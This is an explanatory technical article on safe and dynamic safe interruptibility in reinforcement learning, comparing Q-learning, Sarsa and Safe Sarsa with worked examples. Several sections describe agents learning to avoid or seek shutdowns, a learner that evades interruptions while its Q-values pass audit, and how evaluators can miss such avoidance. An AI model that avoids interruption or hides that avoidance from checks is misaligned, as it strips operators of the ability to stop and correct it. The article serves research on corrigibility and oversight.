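# Dynamic safe interruptibility: keeping a reinforcement-learning agent's learning unaffected by being switched off during training

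## Repeated interruption during learning and how it differs from a one-time off-switch

A machine that learns by trial and error has dynamic safe interruptibility if interruptions do not change what it learns from each experience or prevent it from trying every action open to it. An interruption here is an outside intervention that stops the learner, or replaces its action, for one or more steps. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term for groups of machines that learn side by side, building on a 2016 definition for a single learner. Both definitions address the concern that a machine stopped repeatedly may learn to avoid or cause interruptions, even though nobody designed it to do either.

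### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for making decisions in sequence. An *agent*, the learning program together with whatever it controls, acts in an *environment*. At each time step, the agent observes the environment's *state* (such as a robot's position) and takes an *action*. It then receives a numerical *reward*, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's *policy* is the rule, which may involve chance, for picking an action in each state. The aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. The agent usually has to learn one from experience because it starts without knowing how the environment will respond.

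A reward usually counts for less the later it comes, because it is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting favours quick routes and keeps the total reward finite in a task that never ends. Other tasks are split into *episodes*, each of which ends when the agent reaches a final state, after which it starts again.

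Many agents keep a table of *Q-values*. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if it takes a given action in a given state. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, corrects one entry of the table after every step:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × highest Q-value in the next state]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence in the brackets, where r is the reward just received. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the learning rate is 0.1, the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the highest Q-value in the next state is 3. The term in brackets is then 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, and the new estimate is (1 − 0.1) × 2 + 0.1 × 3.7 = 2.17.

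An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value might never discover that another action is better, so it needs *exploration*. A common method is to act at random with some small probability and otherwise take the action with the highest Q-value.

When an agent explores, it sometimes takes an action other than the one it currently rates best, and algorithms handle this in two ways. Q-learning updates its estimate using the value of the best next action, even if the agent then takes a different one. It is an *off-policy* method, which means that it learns the value of one behaviour while following another. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the value of the action that the agent takes next. If that was a poor exploratory action with a Q-value of 1, the brackets in the example come to only 1.9 and the estimate falls from 2 to 1.99. Sarsa is *on-policy*, which means that it learns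 the value of the behaviour the agent follows, including its exploratory mistakes. The distinction matters for interruptions because they also make an agent depart from its own choice.

### The warehouse robot

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can either stay inside a warehouse and sort boxes or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more to the owner, so the robot earns a reward of 1 for carrying and 0.6 for sorting. It rains half the time, and when rain catches the robot outdoors, a staff member shuts it down and brings it inside, and the robot earns nothing for the trip.

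Over many trips, carrying yields an average reward of 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting. If the robot has a learning rate of 0.1, treats each trip as a separate episode and starts with a correct estimate of 1 for carrying, one shutdown lowers the estimate to 0.9, and five in a row lower it to 0.59, already below sorting. With an even mix of wet and dry trips, the estimate falls below 0.6, on average, after sixteen trips and settles around 0.5. The robot then goes out only when it happens to explore. Because it cannot predict rain, it gives up the dry trips along with the wet ones. If the owner later put a roof over the yard and the shutdowns stopped, the robot would still be sorting boxes for 0.6 when it could get 1 by carrying them.

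These numbers work only if each trip counts as one choice. In Orseau and Armstrong's diagram, a trip takes two steps, going outside with reward 0 and then carrying the box with reward 1. A dry trip therefore averages 0.5 per step against 0.6 for sorting, and a robot that maximised average reward per step would stay indoors even if it never rained. Discounting does not change this, because an endless run of dry trips is then worth γ/(1 + γ) on a per-step scale, which never exceeds one half. If the reward for carrying were 2, dry trips would average 1 per step and the shutdowns would bring the average down to 0.5, as intended. The error affects only the illustration, since the proofs in the paper do not use the warehouse.

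Interruptions can also bias the robot toward being shut down. If the staff who fetched the robot also brought in its box, faster than the robot could, and the robot got the credit, shutdowns would increase its reward and it would learn to seek them. Orseau and Armstrong wanted to prevent both biases.

Learning goes wrong in the warehouse because the update attributes the zero to carrying, the action the robot chose, although the staff caused it. Orseau and Armstrong proposed treating a stop as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. During the interruption, the robot follows an *interruption policy*, such as standing still, and the update attributes the zero to standing still. Whether the zero then affects the value of going outside depends on the update rule, and Q-learning and Sarsa differ in this respect.

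The 2016 method leaves the agent's rewards unchanged, though popular summaries sometimes describe a different remedy. *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, a 2017 press release from EPFL, the Swiss institute where El Mhamdi's team worked, describes the 2016 solution as weighting the robot's points by the chance of rain. That is closer to Armstrong's 2015 idea of giving the agent a reward to compensate for an interruption.

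### One shutdown and many stops

Whether an agent will accept a single shutdown is a separate problem. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses it as a "one-shot decision problem" in which a robot faces a human who can switch it off. The robot can bypass the switch, leave the choice to the human, or switch itself off. It does not need to have experienced a shutdown, because it compares the outcomes in advance and leaves the switch alone only if doing so comes out best.

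The warehouse robot has learned to avoid the place where people press its off-switch, but it did so without any such foresight. Its table of values does not represent the switch, and it would halt at once if somebody pressed the button. Stopping the robot once to check that it halts would not reveal the problem, which is how repeated stops changed its habits while it was learning. Likewise, a good result on the learning problem does not show how an agent would respond to a single shutdown. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, pointed out that methods of this kind change only what happens after an actual interruption, so they offer no protection against an agent that foresees a shutdown it has never undergone.

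The two problems call for opposite responses to the same button press. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is evidence about what the human wants, so the robot does well to heed it. Orseau and Armstrong want an agent whose understanding of its task stays the same however often people stop it. They assume that the operator "has designed a correct reward function for the task", so a stop gives no information about the task, and an agent that learned from it would learn something false. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regarded the two lines of work as complementary. They studied when the best policy lets a human switch the agent off, while Orseau and Armstrong studied when switching it off leaves learning undisturbed.

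The case for safe interruptibility depends heavily on the reward function being correct. If it is wrong, and operators keep stopping the agent because it is pursuing the wrong goal, a safely interruptible learner will keep learning to pursue that goal, as if nobody had objected, until somebody rewrites the reward function. Even the warehouse example doesn't perfectly fit the assumption of a correct reward. If rain damages the robot, a complete reward function would presumably penalize it for getting wet, but Orseau and Armstrong stipulate that the rain is not part of the task.

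Some designers want the agent to learn from interruptions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews current methods for training physical robots with a human on hand to take over. In one of them, HIL-SERL, the system stores the human's corrective actions both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience for the robot to learn from. An update that ignored the takeover would waste the human's effort. Scheduled stops are a mixed case. Orseau and Armstrong noted that an agent interrupted at 2 a.m. every day should not resist, but it should leave its work in good order beforehand, so it has to know that the stop is coming. They thought this might need a completely different solution. Designers therefore have to decide early which interruptions are instruction and which are mere disturbances, for which safe interruptibility is a requirement.

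### What operators stand to lose

A robot that sorts boxes when it should be carrying them costs its owner some money. Losing the ability to intervene is more serious. El Mhamdi and colleagues illustrated this with two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars learn continuously. They earn reward for reaching their destination quickly and receive a small penalty for coming too close to the vehicle ahead. Without interruptions, they learn to drive fast and far apart.

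However, Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He does not brake when Bob's car is right behind him, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore does better by tailgating, since the penalty for being close is small and it avoids the slowdowns. One day, Adam's car is going too fast for the bends on a snowy road. His brake works, but he is afraid to use it because Bob's car is right behind him.

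This is a thought experiment, like the warehouse, and it depends on the penalty for closeness being small compared with the penalty for delay. But it shows how people can lose an intervention without any machine disobeying them. Adam's car always obeys him, while Bob's car, which nobody interrupts, learns from the interruptions of Adam's car and makes them too dangerous to repeat. Operators who know that each stop may teach the system something will also hesitate to use the stop, which makes it much less useful in an emergency. El Mhamdi and colleagues add that Adam might be malicious and brake on purpose to train Bob's car to drive dangerously. This would not work if the car's learning ignored interruptions.

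Learning from interruptions can also cause problems when the agent leaves its training environment. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016), the Oxford research centre where Armstrong worked, gave the example of a Mars rover that engineers train on Earth. The engineers shut it down and return it to the start whenever it strays out of bounds. Nobody will do that on Mars, so anything the rover has learned about the shutdowns will no longer apply. The institute's other example was an automated delivery vehicle that its owners do not fully trust, and which should not learn to behave differently when somebody is watching.

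An interruption can cause harm even when it leaves learning undisturbed. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated drones whose navigation policy keeps a short-term memory of recent observations. After a supervisor briefly took control and then returned it, the risk of collision rose. The override had altered the policy's memory, which can happen even after an agent has finished training.

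### From the "big red button" to the dynamic version

The idea grew out of work on *corrigibility*, the aim of building agents that let people correct them. In March 2016, while the joint paper was still under review, *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents* (Armstrong, 2016) distinguished "corrigibility", safely changing an agent's values, from "interruptibility", safely changing its policy. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, explained the joint paper's goal in similar terms, saying that an agent should act as though it will never be interrupted again, however many times it has been interrupted before.

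Orseau and Armstrong had written of an operator pressing "the big red button", and the press took up the phrase. The headline of Business Insider's *Google has developed a 'big red button'* described a device for stopping AI from causing harm, though the article also mentioned agents that learn to prevent people from taking control. Motherboard's *Google researchers have come up with an AI kill switch* went further and described a safely interruptible AI as one that people can always shut down.

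Under the 2016 method, the agent ignores some of the stop signals it receives while learning, because an agent that obeyed every one might never explore enough to master its task. The share it ignores shrinks towards zero over time. El Mhamdi and colleagues called the newspaper description misleading because installing a kill switch is not a technical challenge. The difficulty is keeping the agent from adapting to the switch as it learns.

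"Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning", presented at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference in December 2017, also addresses the effect of interruptions on learning, but uses a different criterion from the 2016 definition of safe interruptibility. The 2016 definition is based on whether an agent's final policy is the best one for the task without interruptions. When several agents learn at once, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and most algorithms aren't guaranteed to reach an optimum. The dynamic definition therefore applies to individual learning steps.

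## Stating the requirement: two definitions of safe interruptibility

Both definitions start from the same mathematical description of an interruption, which Orseau and Armstrong call an *interruption scheme*, ⟨I, θ, πᴵᴺᵀ⟩. Here, I is a rule for when an interruption should start, θ is the probability that the agent obeys, and πᴵᴺᵀ is the policy it follows if it does.

### The interruption scheme

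The *initiation function* I takes the agent's history of actions and observations and returns a number between 0 and 1. It might return 1 when a robot reaches the edge of a cliff, or when a signal arrives from an operator's remote control. The designers choose I, so people can interrupt the agent only in ways the designers provided for. El Mhamdi and colleagues simplify I to the position of a stop button, with I = 1 when it is down and I = 0 when it is up.

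The interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ can be any behaviour, such as standing still or stepping back from the cliff. In the drone example from *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018), it is a safe landing.

The *response probability* θ is the probability that the agent obeys once I = 1. It can change over time, and θₜ is its value at step t. Together with the base policy π, which the agent would follow if nobody interrupted it, these parts give the *interruptible policy*:

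INTθ(π)(a | s) = θₜ I(s) × πᴵᴺᵀ(a | s) + (1 − θₜ I(s)) × π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the base policy picks action a in state s. Suppose the button is down, θ is 0.9, and the interruption policy is to stand still. Under the base policy, the robot would move forward with probability 0.8 and stand still with probability 0.2. With the interruption, it stands still with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 and moves forward with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If either θ or I is 0, the formula reduces to the base policy.

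Orseau and Armstrong write that θ and I are "part of the agent and not of the environment", so θ should not be mistaken for the chance that a human presses the button. The agent observes the press. Åslund and colleagues make this explicit by splitting a state in which the agent can be stopped into two, which differ only in whether someone has sent the signal. If an operator presses the button twice as often, the agent is in the button-down state more often, but θ stays the same until a designer changes the agent.

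During learning, θ has to stay below 1 so that the agent keeps exploring, and the conference version of the paper by El Mhamdi and colleagues includes this limit in the scheme. Both definitions therefore differ from the everyday sense of the word. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" to mean that operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. A learner that ignores one stop signal in ten fails that standard but may satisfy both of the learning definitions. In the 2017 paper, "interruptible" on its own is a very weak term, because a designer can make any policy interruptible by applying the formula above.

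The scheme also counts only overrides as interruptions. An override replaces the agent's action, and the environment responds to the new action as it normally would. Shutting down the warehouse robot is an override if "stand still" is one of its actions. Carrying it indoors is not, strictly speaking, because the person moves the robot whatever action it takes. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, points out the same difference between overriding an agent's action and forcing it to stay where it is. Anyone applying either definition therefore has to check first that the real stop mechanism works as an override.

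Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise the scheme by replacing the formula with an arbitrary function that gives the probability of each action taking place, given the state and the agent's whole policy. This covers interruptions, blocked actions, damaged motors, and a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the agent proceed. Their formulation also separates the *proposed action*, which the agent's policy chose, from the *executed action*, which took place. Conrad and colleagues consider this formulation the closest formal match to the overrides in their drone simulations.

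### The 2016 definition: optimal in the limit

Let V(π, h) be the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it follows policy π from history h onward with no further interruptions. Let π* be the policy that makes this value as high as possible. A base policy π has *asymptotic safe interruptibility* if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is a sequence of response probabilities θₜ that rises to 1 and for which

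V(π*, hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1

The history hₜ comes from the interrupted agent, so it includes every interruption up to time t, but both values are for a future without interruptions. At each time t, the definition therefore compares the reward the agent would earn from then on with the reward the best possible policy would earn from the same point. Interruptions may distort the agent's behaviour early on, but the distortion has to fade.

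Orseau and Armstrong start both policies from the same history because in some environments an agent can make mistakes it cannot undo. A learner that has driven off a cliff cannot match an optimal agent that never did, but it can still do as well as possible from the bottom. They also give a weaker version, in which only the average gap over time has to shrink to zero. This allows for agents that never stop exploring and so occasionally do badly.

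Their example of a policy that fails has two states. In the first, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a gives 1 and leads to the second state. In the second state, action a gives 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, always taking a is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 without interruptions. When θ is 0.5 or more, interruptions reduce this to less than 1.75, whereas always taking b in the first state is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. An agent that maximises the reward it will actually collect therefore stays in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. Its policy remains 0.2 short of the uninterrupted optimum forever, so the definition rules it out even though the agent responds to interruptions perfectly rationally.

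### Why several learners need a different standard

When several agents learn at once, there may be no fixed π* for the 2016 definition to use as a comparison. El Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive a reward of 1 if their choices match. Each agent's best choice is whatever the other is about to choose, which can change between rounds while the other is still learning.

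Replacing the optimum with a *Nash equilibrium*, where no agent would gain by changing its policy alone, raises two problems. The matching game has more than one equilibrium (both agents choosing 0, or both choosing 1), and it is not clear which one an interrupted pair should reach. Agents may also fail to settle on an equilibrium, even in simple games. If a group of learners would have kept cycling between policies without interruptions, a test based on convergence would fail them even though interruptions were not the cause.

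### The 2017 definition: unchanged updates

The dynamic definition instead compares single learning steps. Each of the m agents keeps its own table of Q-values, written Q⁽ⁱ⁾ₜ for agent i at time t. All the agents act at once, and the list of their actions is the *joint action*. Each step produces an experience, which consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The system may filter these experiences before the agents learn from them.

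Such a system has *dynamic safe interruptibility* if it meets two conditions for every initiation function and every interruption policy. The conditions have no names in the paper, so we can call them the "exploration condition" and the "update condition".

The **exploration condition** is that there is a sequence θ, with θₜ → 1, such that for every state s, joint action a and time T, the agents take a in state s at some time t > T.

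**Update condition.** For every agent i, time t, state sₜ, action aₜ and possible table Q,

P(Q⁽ⁱ⁾ₜ₊₁ = Q | Q⁽¹⁾ₜ, …, Q⁽ᵐ⁾ₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Q⁽ⁱ⁾ₜ₊₁ = Q | Q⁽¹⁾ₜ, …, Q⁽ᵐ⁾ₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The exploration condition means that agents keep trying every action in every state, however long they have been learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues call a sequence θ *admissible* if it allows this. The condition only requires that such a sequence exist, so the designer still has to find one and use it.

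In the update condition, the left side is the probability that agent i's table becomes Q after the next update, given everyone's current tables, the state, the action and the response probability θ. The right side is the same probability without conditioning on θ. They are equal when θ makes no difference once the rest is known. The condition concerns probabilities because the reward and the next state may be partly random, so even an undisturbed agent can learn different things from the same action. The action aₜ is the joint action if the agent can see what the others do, and otherwise only its own. This distinction matters a great deal when several agents train together. For a single agent, Åslund and colleagues drop the indices and write P(Qₜ₊₁ = Q | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ = Q | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

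An implementer must make sure that aₜ is the executed action. Consider a robot with a single state, in which moving earns 1 and standing still earns 0. Its stop button is always down, and its interruption policy is to stand still. To keep the arithmetic short, let the discount factor be 0, the learning rate 0.1, and the current Q-value of moving 0.5.

If the robot records executed actions, every record of moving comes with a reward of 1. The update raises the Q-value to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, whatever θ is. If the robot records proposed actions, it will sometimes propose to move, stand still because of the override, and store "moved, reward 0". The new Q-value is 0.55 with probability 1 − θ and 0.45 with probability θ, which violates the update condition. The update formula is the same in both cases, so determining whether an agent meets the requirement also requires knowing whether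 it records executed or proposed actions.

### Three consequences

El Mhamdi and colleagues list three properties that follow from their definition. One is that interruptions do not prevent exploration, which restates the exploration condition.

An agent also learns the same thing from a given experience as it would if no agent were interruptible, because the update condition holds for every response probability at step t. Agents with a response probability of 0 never respond to the button, and the probabilities on the left side of the condition must be the same for them as for agents that respond nine times out of ten.

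The remaining property concerns *fixed points*, the tables at which learning comes to rest on average. A set of tables Q* is a fixed point if, for every agent i, state s and action a,

Q*⁽ⁱ⁾(s, a) = E[Q⁽ⁱ⁾ₜ₊₁(s, a) | Qₜ = Q*, s, a, θ]

The equation holds when the expected result of an update is the value already in the table. The expectation is the average of the entry for s and a over every table the update could produce, weighted by each table's probability. Under the update condition, none of these probabilities depends on θ, so the expectation does not either, and the equation has the same solutions with and without interruptions. Interruptions therefore cannot make the agents settle on values that would have been impossible without them.

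For example, if the one-state robot records executed actions, the fixed point for moving is 1 at every θ. If it records proposed actions, the fixed point is (1 − θ) × 1 + θ × 0 = 1 − θ, or 0.1 when θ is 0.9. As θ approaches 1, the robot's reason to move disappears because the value of moving falls to that of standing still.

None of this guarantees that the agents will reach a fixed point at all.

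### What interruptions can still change

El Mhamdi and colleagues say that their definition preserves the "one-step learning dynamics", and the words "one-step" are important. The update condition takes the current table, state and action as given. Interruptions affect all three. For a single agent, the overall probability of finding a particular table after the next step is

P(Qₜ₊₁ = Q | θ) = Σ P(Qₜ₊₁ = Q | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ) × P(Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ | θ)

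where the sum runs over all current tables, states and actions. The update condition removes θ from the first factor but not from the second, because interruptions influence where the agent goes and what it does there. One of the conference's reviewers summarised the paper by El Mhamdi and colleagues as requiring that the probability of seeing a particular Q-value during training should not change. That is a stronger property, and the definition does not provide it. Two copies of the same agent, one of them often interrupted, can have very different tables after a thousand steps even though both satisfy the definition.

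For example, a robot whose interruption policy sends it back to its dock will learn accurate values quickly for the area around the dock and slowly for the far end of the building. For a single Q-learner in a finite environment, the interruptions delay learning but do not permanently bias it. Q-learning has only one fixed point in that setting, and the agent eventually reaches it given enough exploration and a suitable learning rate.

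With several learners, the effect can be permanent. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that interruptions may cause some values to be updated more often than others, and that this can push learning towards one of several equilibria. In the matching game, suppose that both agents can see the joint action, start with all Q-values at 0, use a learning rate of 0.1, and play their part in whichever joint action has the highest value. Operators often interrupt both agents, which makes each choose 1. After 20 updates, the value of both choosing 1 is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. If both have chosen 0 only five times, the value of that pair is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. When they aren't interrupted, the agents go on choosing 1, which keeps its value higher.

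Every update in this example is exactly what it would have been without a stop button, and the agents could have reached the equilibrium where both choose 1 without being interrupted. But the interruptions determined which equilibrium they reached. In a game where one equilibrium is more dangerous to bystanders than another, an operator would care which one the agents reach, and dynamic safe interruptibility does not prevent interruptions from leading them to the more dangerous one.

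### How the definitions compare

Another reviewer of the 2017 paper asked whether either definition implies the other. Neither does, as a few simple examples with a single learner show. The dynamic definition is therefore not simply the weaker of the two, although Åslund and colleagues write that it "relaxes the criterion of asymptotic optimality". Except for the result for the optimal policy, which Orseau and Armstrong prove, and the example of deleted episodes, the verdicts below are inferences from the formulas rather than published results. They assume a suitable schedule for θ and, except in the first row, enough exploration.

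| Learner | Optimal in the limit (2016) | Exploration condition (2017) | Update condition (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the optimal policy from the start and never explores | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explores but never updates its Q-values | No, barring a lucky start | Yes | Yes |
| Q-learner that learns more slowly as θ rises | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deletes every episode that contains an interruption | No | Yes | No |
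| Q-learner that also counts overrides and avoids the places where they happen | No | Yes | Yes, for its Q-values |

The 2017 definition alone does not ensure that an agent learns its task well. A learner that never updates meets the update condition, because its table stays the same after each step with probability 1, whatever θ is. Dynamic safe interruptibility guarantees protection against only one kind of disturbance. Åslund and colleagues' definition of a "virtuously safe" learner lists dynamic safe interruptibility and convergence as separate requirements.

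On a literal reading, a system that filtered out all its experiences before learning would also pass, because the exploration condition refers to what the agents do, not to which experiences they keep. El Mhamdi and colleagues evidently want more, because when they prove that their own method of discarding interrupted steps is safe, they also show that the remaining experiences cover every state and action.

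The slow learner errs in the opposite direction. Suppose it multiplies its learning rate by 1 − θ/2. In the one-state robot, when θ is 0.9, an update that would have raised the value of moving from 0.5 to 0.55 raises it only to 0.5275. This breaks the update condition, but the learner still arrives at the right values because the factor never falls below one half. The update condition is therefore sufficient to keep the fixed points in place but not necessary, and a single learner that violates it may be harmless.

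Deleting interrupted episodes to stop an agent from learning about interruptions fails both definitions. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short post that both papers cite, gives an example. At the start, action b is worth γ/2, and action a is worth γ/3 because it leads to a state that can end in either a good or a bad outcome. With γ = 0.9, b is worth 0.45 and a is worth 0.30, so b is better. Suppose the agent is interrupted whenever it reaches the bad outcome, and the system deletes the whole episode. Only the good outcomes remain in the data, so the estimate for a doubles to 0.60. The agent then switches to a and is interrupted more often than before. The bias persists even if the agent occasionally fails to respond to an interruption. The update condition fails because whether an experience is kept depends on what happened after it, which depends on θ.

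An evaluator is most likely to miss the learner that counts overrides. It updates a table of Q-values by Q-learning and keeps a separate record of where overrides have occurred. When it chooses an action, it subtracts a penalty for places with many overrides. An audit of its Q-values would find nothing wrong, but the agent still avoids interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues anticipated the general problem when discussing agents that predict the strategies of others. They write that for such agents the update condition should apply to every quantity the policy depends on, not just the Q-values. The record of overrides would fail this extended condition because its contents depend directly on θ.

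An agent that avoids interruptions fails the 2016 definition whenever avoiding them reduces its reward, because its policy is then suboptimal. But the definition compares only the values of policies. If two routes to the goal give the same reward and only one passes the stop button, an agent that always takes the other route has a gap of zero and satisfies the definition. *AI Safety Gridworlds* states the practical aim as building agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions. An agent can satisfy the 2016 definition and still miss this aim whenever avoiding interruptions doesn't reduce its reward.

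## Choosing an update rule that ignores interruptions

Whether a learner meets the update condition depends mostly on how it values the state that follows an action. Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa, a variant that Orseau and Armstrong introduced, differ only in how they do this. After each step, all three move the estimate for the executed action towards a *target*, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Sarsa bases that value on the agent's next action, even if an override caused it, so it fails both definitions of safe interruptibility.

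### Three targets compared

Let r be the reward and s′ the next state.

| Algorithm | Target | Next action a′ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ × Q(s′, a′) | The action with the highest Q-value in s′ |
| Sarsa | r + γ × Q(s′, a′) | The action executed in s′, after any override |
| Safe Sarsa | r + γ × Q(s′, a′) | An action drawn from the base policy, whether or not it takes place |

Suppose the reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. In s′, the best action has a Q-value of 3 and standing still has a Q-value of 1. The stop button is down in s′, the interruption policy is to stand still, and θ is 0.9. Assume also that the agent does not explore, which keeps the arithmetic short.

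Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, whether or not the robot then stops. Safe Sarsa has the same target because the base policy would choose the best action. Sarsa's target depends on the action the robot actually takes next. If the robot ignores the button, which happens with probability 0.1, the target is 3.7. If it obeys, with probability 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Sarsa's average target is therefore 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 3.7 = 2.08.

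Rearranging the equation that Orseau and Armstrong use for interrupted Sarsa isolates the difference. For a given next state, on average,

Sarsa's target = Safe Sarsa's target + γ × θ × I(s′) × [mean Q-value under πᴵᴺᵀ − mean Q-value under π]

Both means are for actions in s′. In the example, the last term is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 × (1 − 3) = −1.62, which is the whole difference between 3.7 and 2.08. The interruption affects the estimate through this term, and later updates pass the effect back to earlier states.

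When the term is negative, Sarsa learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. The term can also be positive, which teaches Sarsa to seek supervision, if the agent explores a lot and the interruption policy picks good actions more reliably than the agent does. As exploration fades, the base policy almost always takes the action with the highest Q-value. No interruption policy can pick an action with a higher one, so only the tendency to avoid interruptions remains.

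Åslund and colleagues illustrate the difference with a standard exercise in which an agent crosses a grid with a cliff along one edge and acts at random a fifth of the time. A Q-learner walks close to the edge and sometimes falls off while exploring, whereas Sarsa keeps its distance because its estimates include its own missteps. If a zone where operators interrupt the agent replaces the cliff, Sarsa avoids the operators for the same reason. While Safe Sarsa explores, its targets include its own random actions but leave out the operators' overrides, so it can stay clear of a real cliff without learning to avoid the operators. This gives a designer who wants a cautious learner a reason to prefer Safe Sarsa to Q-learning.

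Safe Sarsa is easy to implement if the agent draws a proposed action before the system applies any override. The proposed action comes from the base policy, so it can serve as a′. On the next step, however, the agent must update the entry for the executed action.

### Neutral update rules

El Mhamdi and colleagues turn this comparison into a general test. An update rule is *neutral* if it meets two conditions:

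- The update formula does not depend on θ.
- Each experience that the agent learns from is independent of θ, given the state, the joint action and the Q-values.

Q-learning is neutral. Its update formula does not contain θ, and its experiences contain only the state, action, reward and next state. An override affects the reward and next state only by changing the action. Sarsa's formula does not contain θ either, but its experiences include the next action, which depends on θ, so it breaks the condition on experiences. Safe Sarsa is neutral because it draws the next action used in its update from the base policy.

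Their Corollary 2.1 states that a single agent with a neutral update rule has dynamic safe interruptibility if its exploration rate is "compatible with interruptions". The rate must fall to zero slowly enough for the agent to keep trying every action in every state, even as θ rises to 1.

The proof of the update condition takes one line. For Q-learning with a fixed learning rate, the probability that the new estimate equals some number q is

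P(new estimate = q | Q, s, a, θ) = Σ P(update gives q | Q, s, a, r, s′) × P(r, s′ | s, a)

where the sum runs over all possible rewards and next states. The first factor does not contain θ because the formula does not use it. The second does not contain θ because interruptions change only the choice of action, and the action is already given. Since each step alters only one entry, the same holds for the whole table.

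The argument fails if the reward depends on whether the agent was interrupted. If an operator subtracts a point whenever the robot has to be stopped, the robot earns less for standing still when it is overridden than when it chooses to. The reward then depends on θ even for a fixed state and action, so Q-learning is no longer neutral.

Targets that span several steps also fail to ignore interruptions. Some versions of Q-learning add up two observed rewards before using a Q-value from the table, so the target is r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × (highest Q-value two steps ahead). The second reward depends on the second action executed, which may be an override, and taking the maximum at the end does not remove that dependence.

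A learning rate that depends on experience causes a subtler problem. In the version of Q-learning that Langlois and Everitt analyse, the learning rate is 1/N, where N is the number of times the agent has taken an action in a given state, including the current one. Suppose moving earns 0 or 1 at random, and the current estimate is 0.5. If the robot has moved twice before, a reward of 1 raises the estimate to 0.67. If it has moved four times before, the same reward raises it only to 0.6. A robot that people often stop has probably moved less, so θ affects the size of the next update even when the table, state and action are held fixed.

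Read literally, the update condition rules out a learner whose learning rate depends on visit counts. El Mhamdi and colleagues let the update depend on the learning rate but omit it from their notation, so it is safest to read the corollary as also taking the learning rate as given. Violating the literal condition is harmless for a single learner, because its estimate still settles on the average of its targets. But an evaluator who compares individual updates should match the visit counts as well as the value tables.

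### The two-state example

The two-state environment in which a reward-maximising agent avoids interruptions also shows why Sarsa fails the 2016 definition. The discount factor is 0.5. In the first state, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a earns 1 and moves it to the second state. In the second state, action a earns 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take action b, which earns 0.

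Interruptions reduce the value of always taking a from 2 to at most 2 − θ/2. The first reward is still 1, but the second contributes 0.5 × (1 − θ) on average, and later rewards add at most 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5, because no reward exceeds 1. When θ is 0.5, the bound is 1.75, which is less than the 1.8 from always taking b in the first state. The true value is lower than the bound because later interruptions reduce it further.

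This bound holds regardless of where the two actions in the second state lead. To calculate the Q-values each algorithm converges to, suppose that both actions lead back to the first state, exploration has faded, and θ stays at 0.9.

| Q-value | Q-learning and Safe Sarsa | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| First state, action a | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| First state, action b | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Second state, action a | 2.0 | 1.9 |
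| Second state, action b | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Sarsa's value for the first state is 1.8, the value of always taking b there. In the second state, a is therefore worth 1 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.9, and b is worth 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. Interruptions force b nine times in ten, so Sarsa's value for the second state is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 1.0. Moving there from the first state is then worth 1 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.5, less than 1.8, so the Sarsa agent stays in the first state.

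In the second state, where the interruptions happen, Sarsa still correctly ranks a above b. The avoidance appears one step earlier, when the agent chooses whether to enter that state. An evaluator who checked the agent's preferences only in states where people interrupt it would miss this avoidance.

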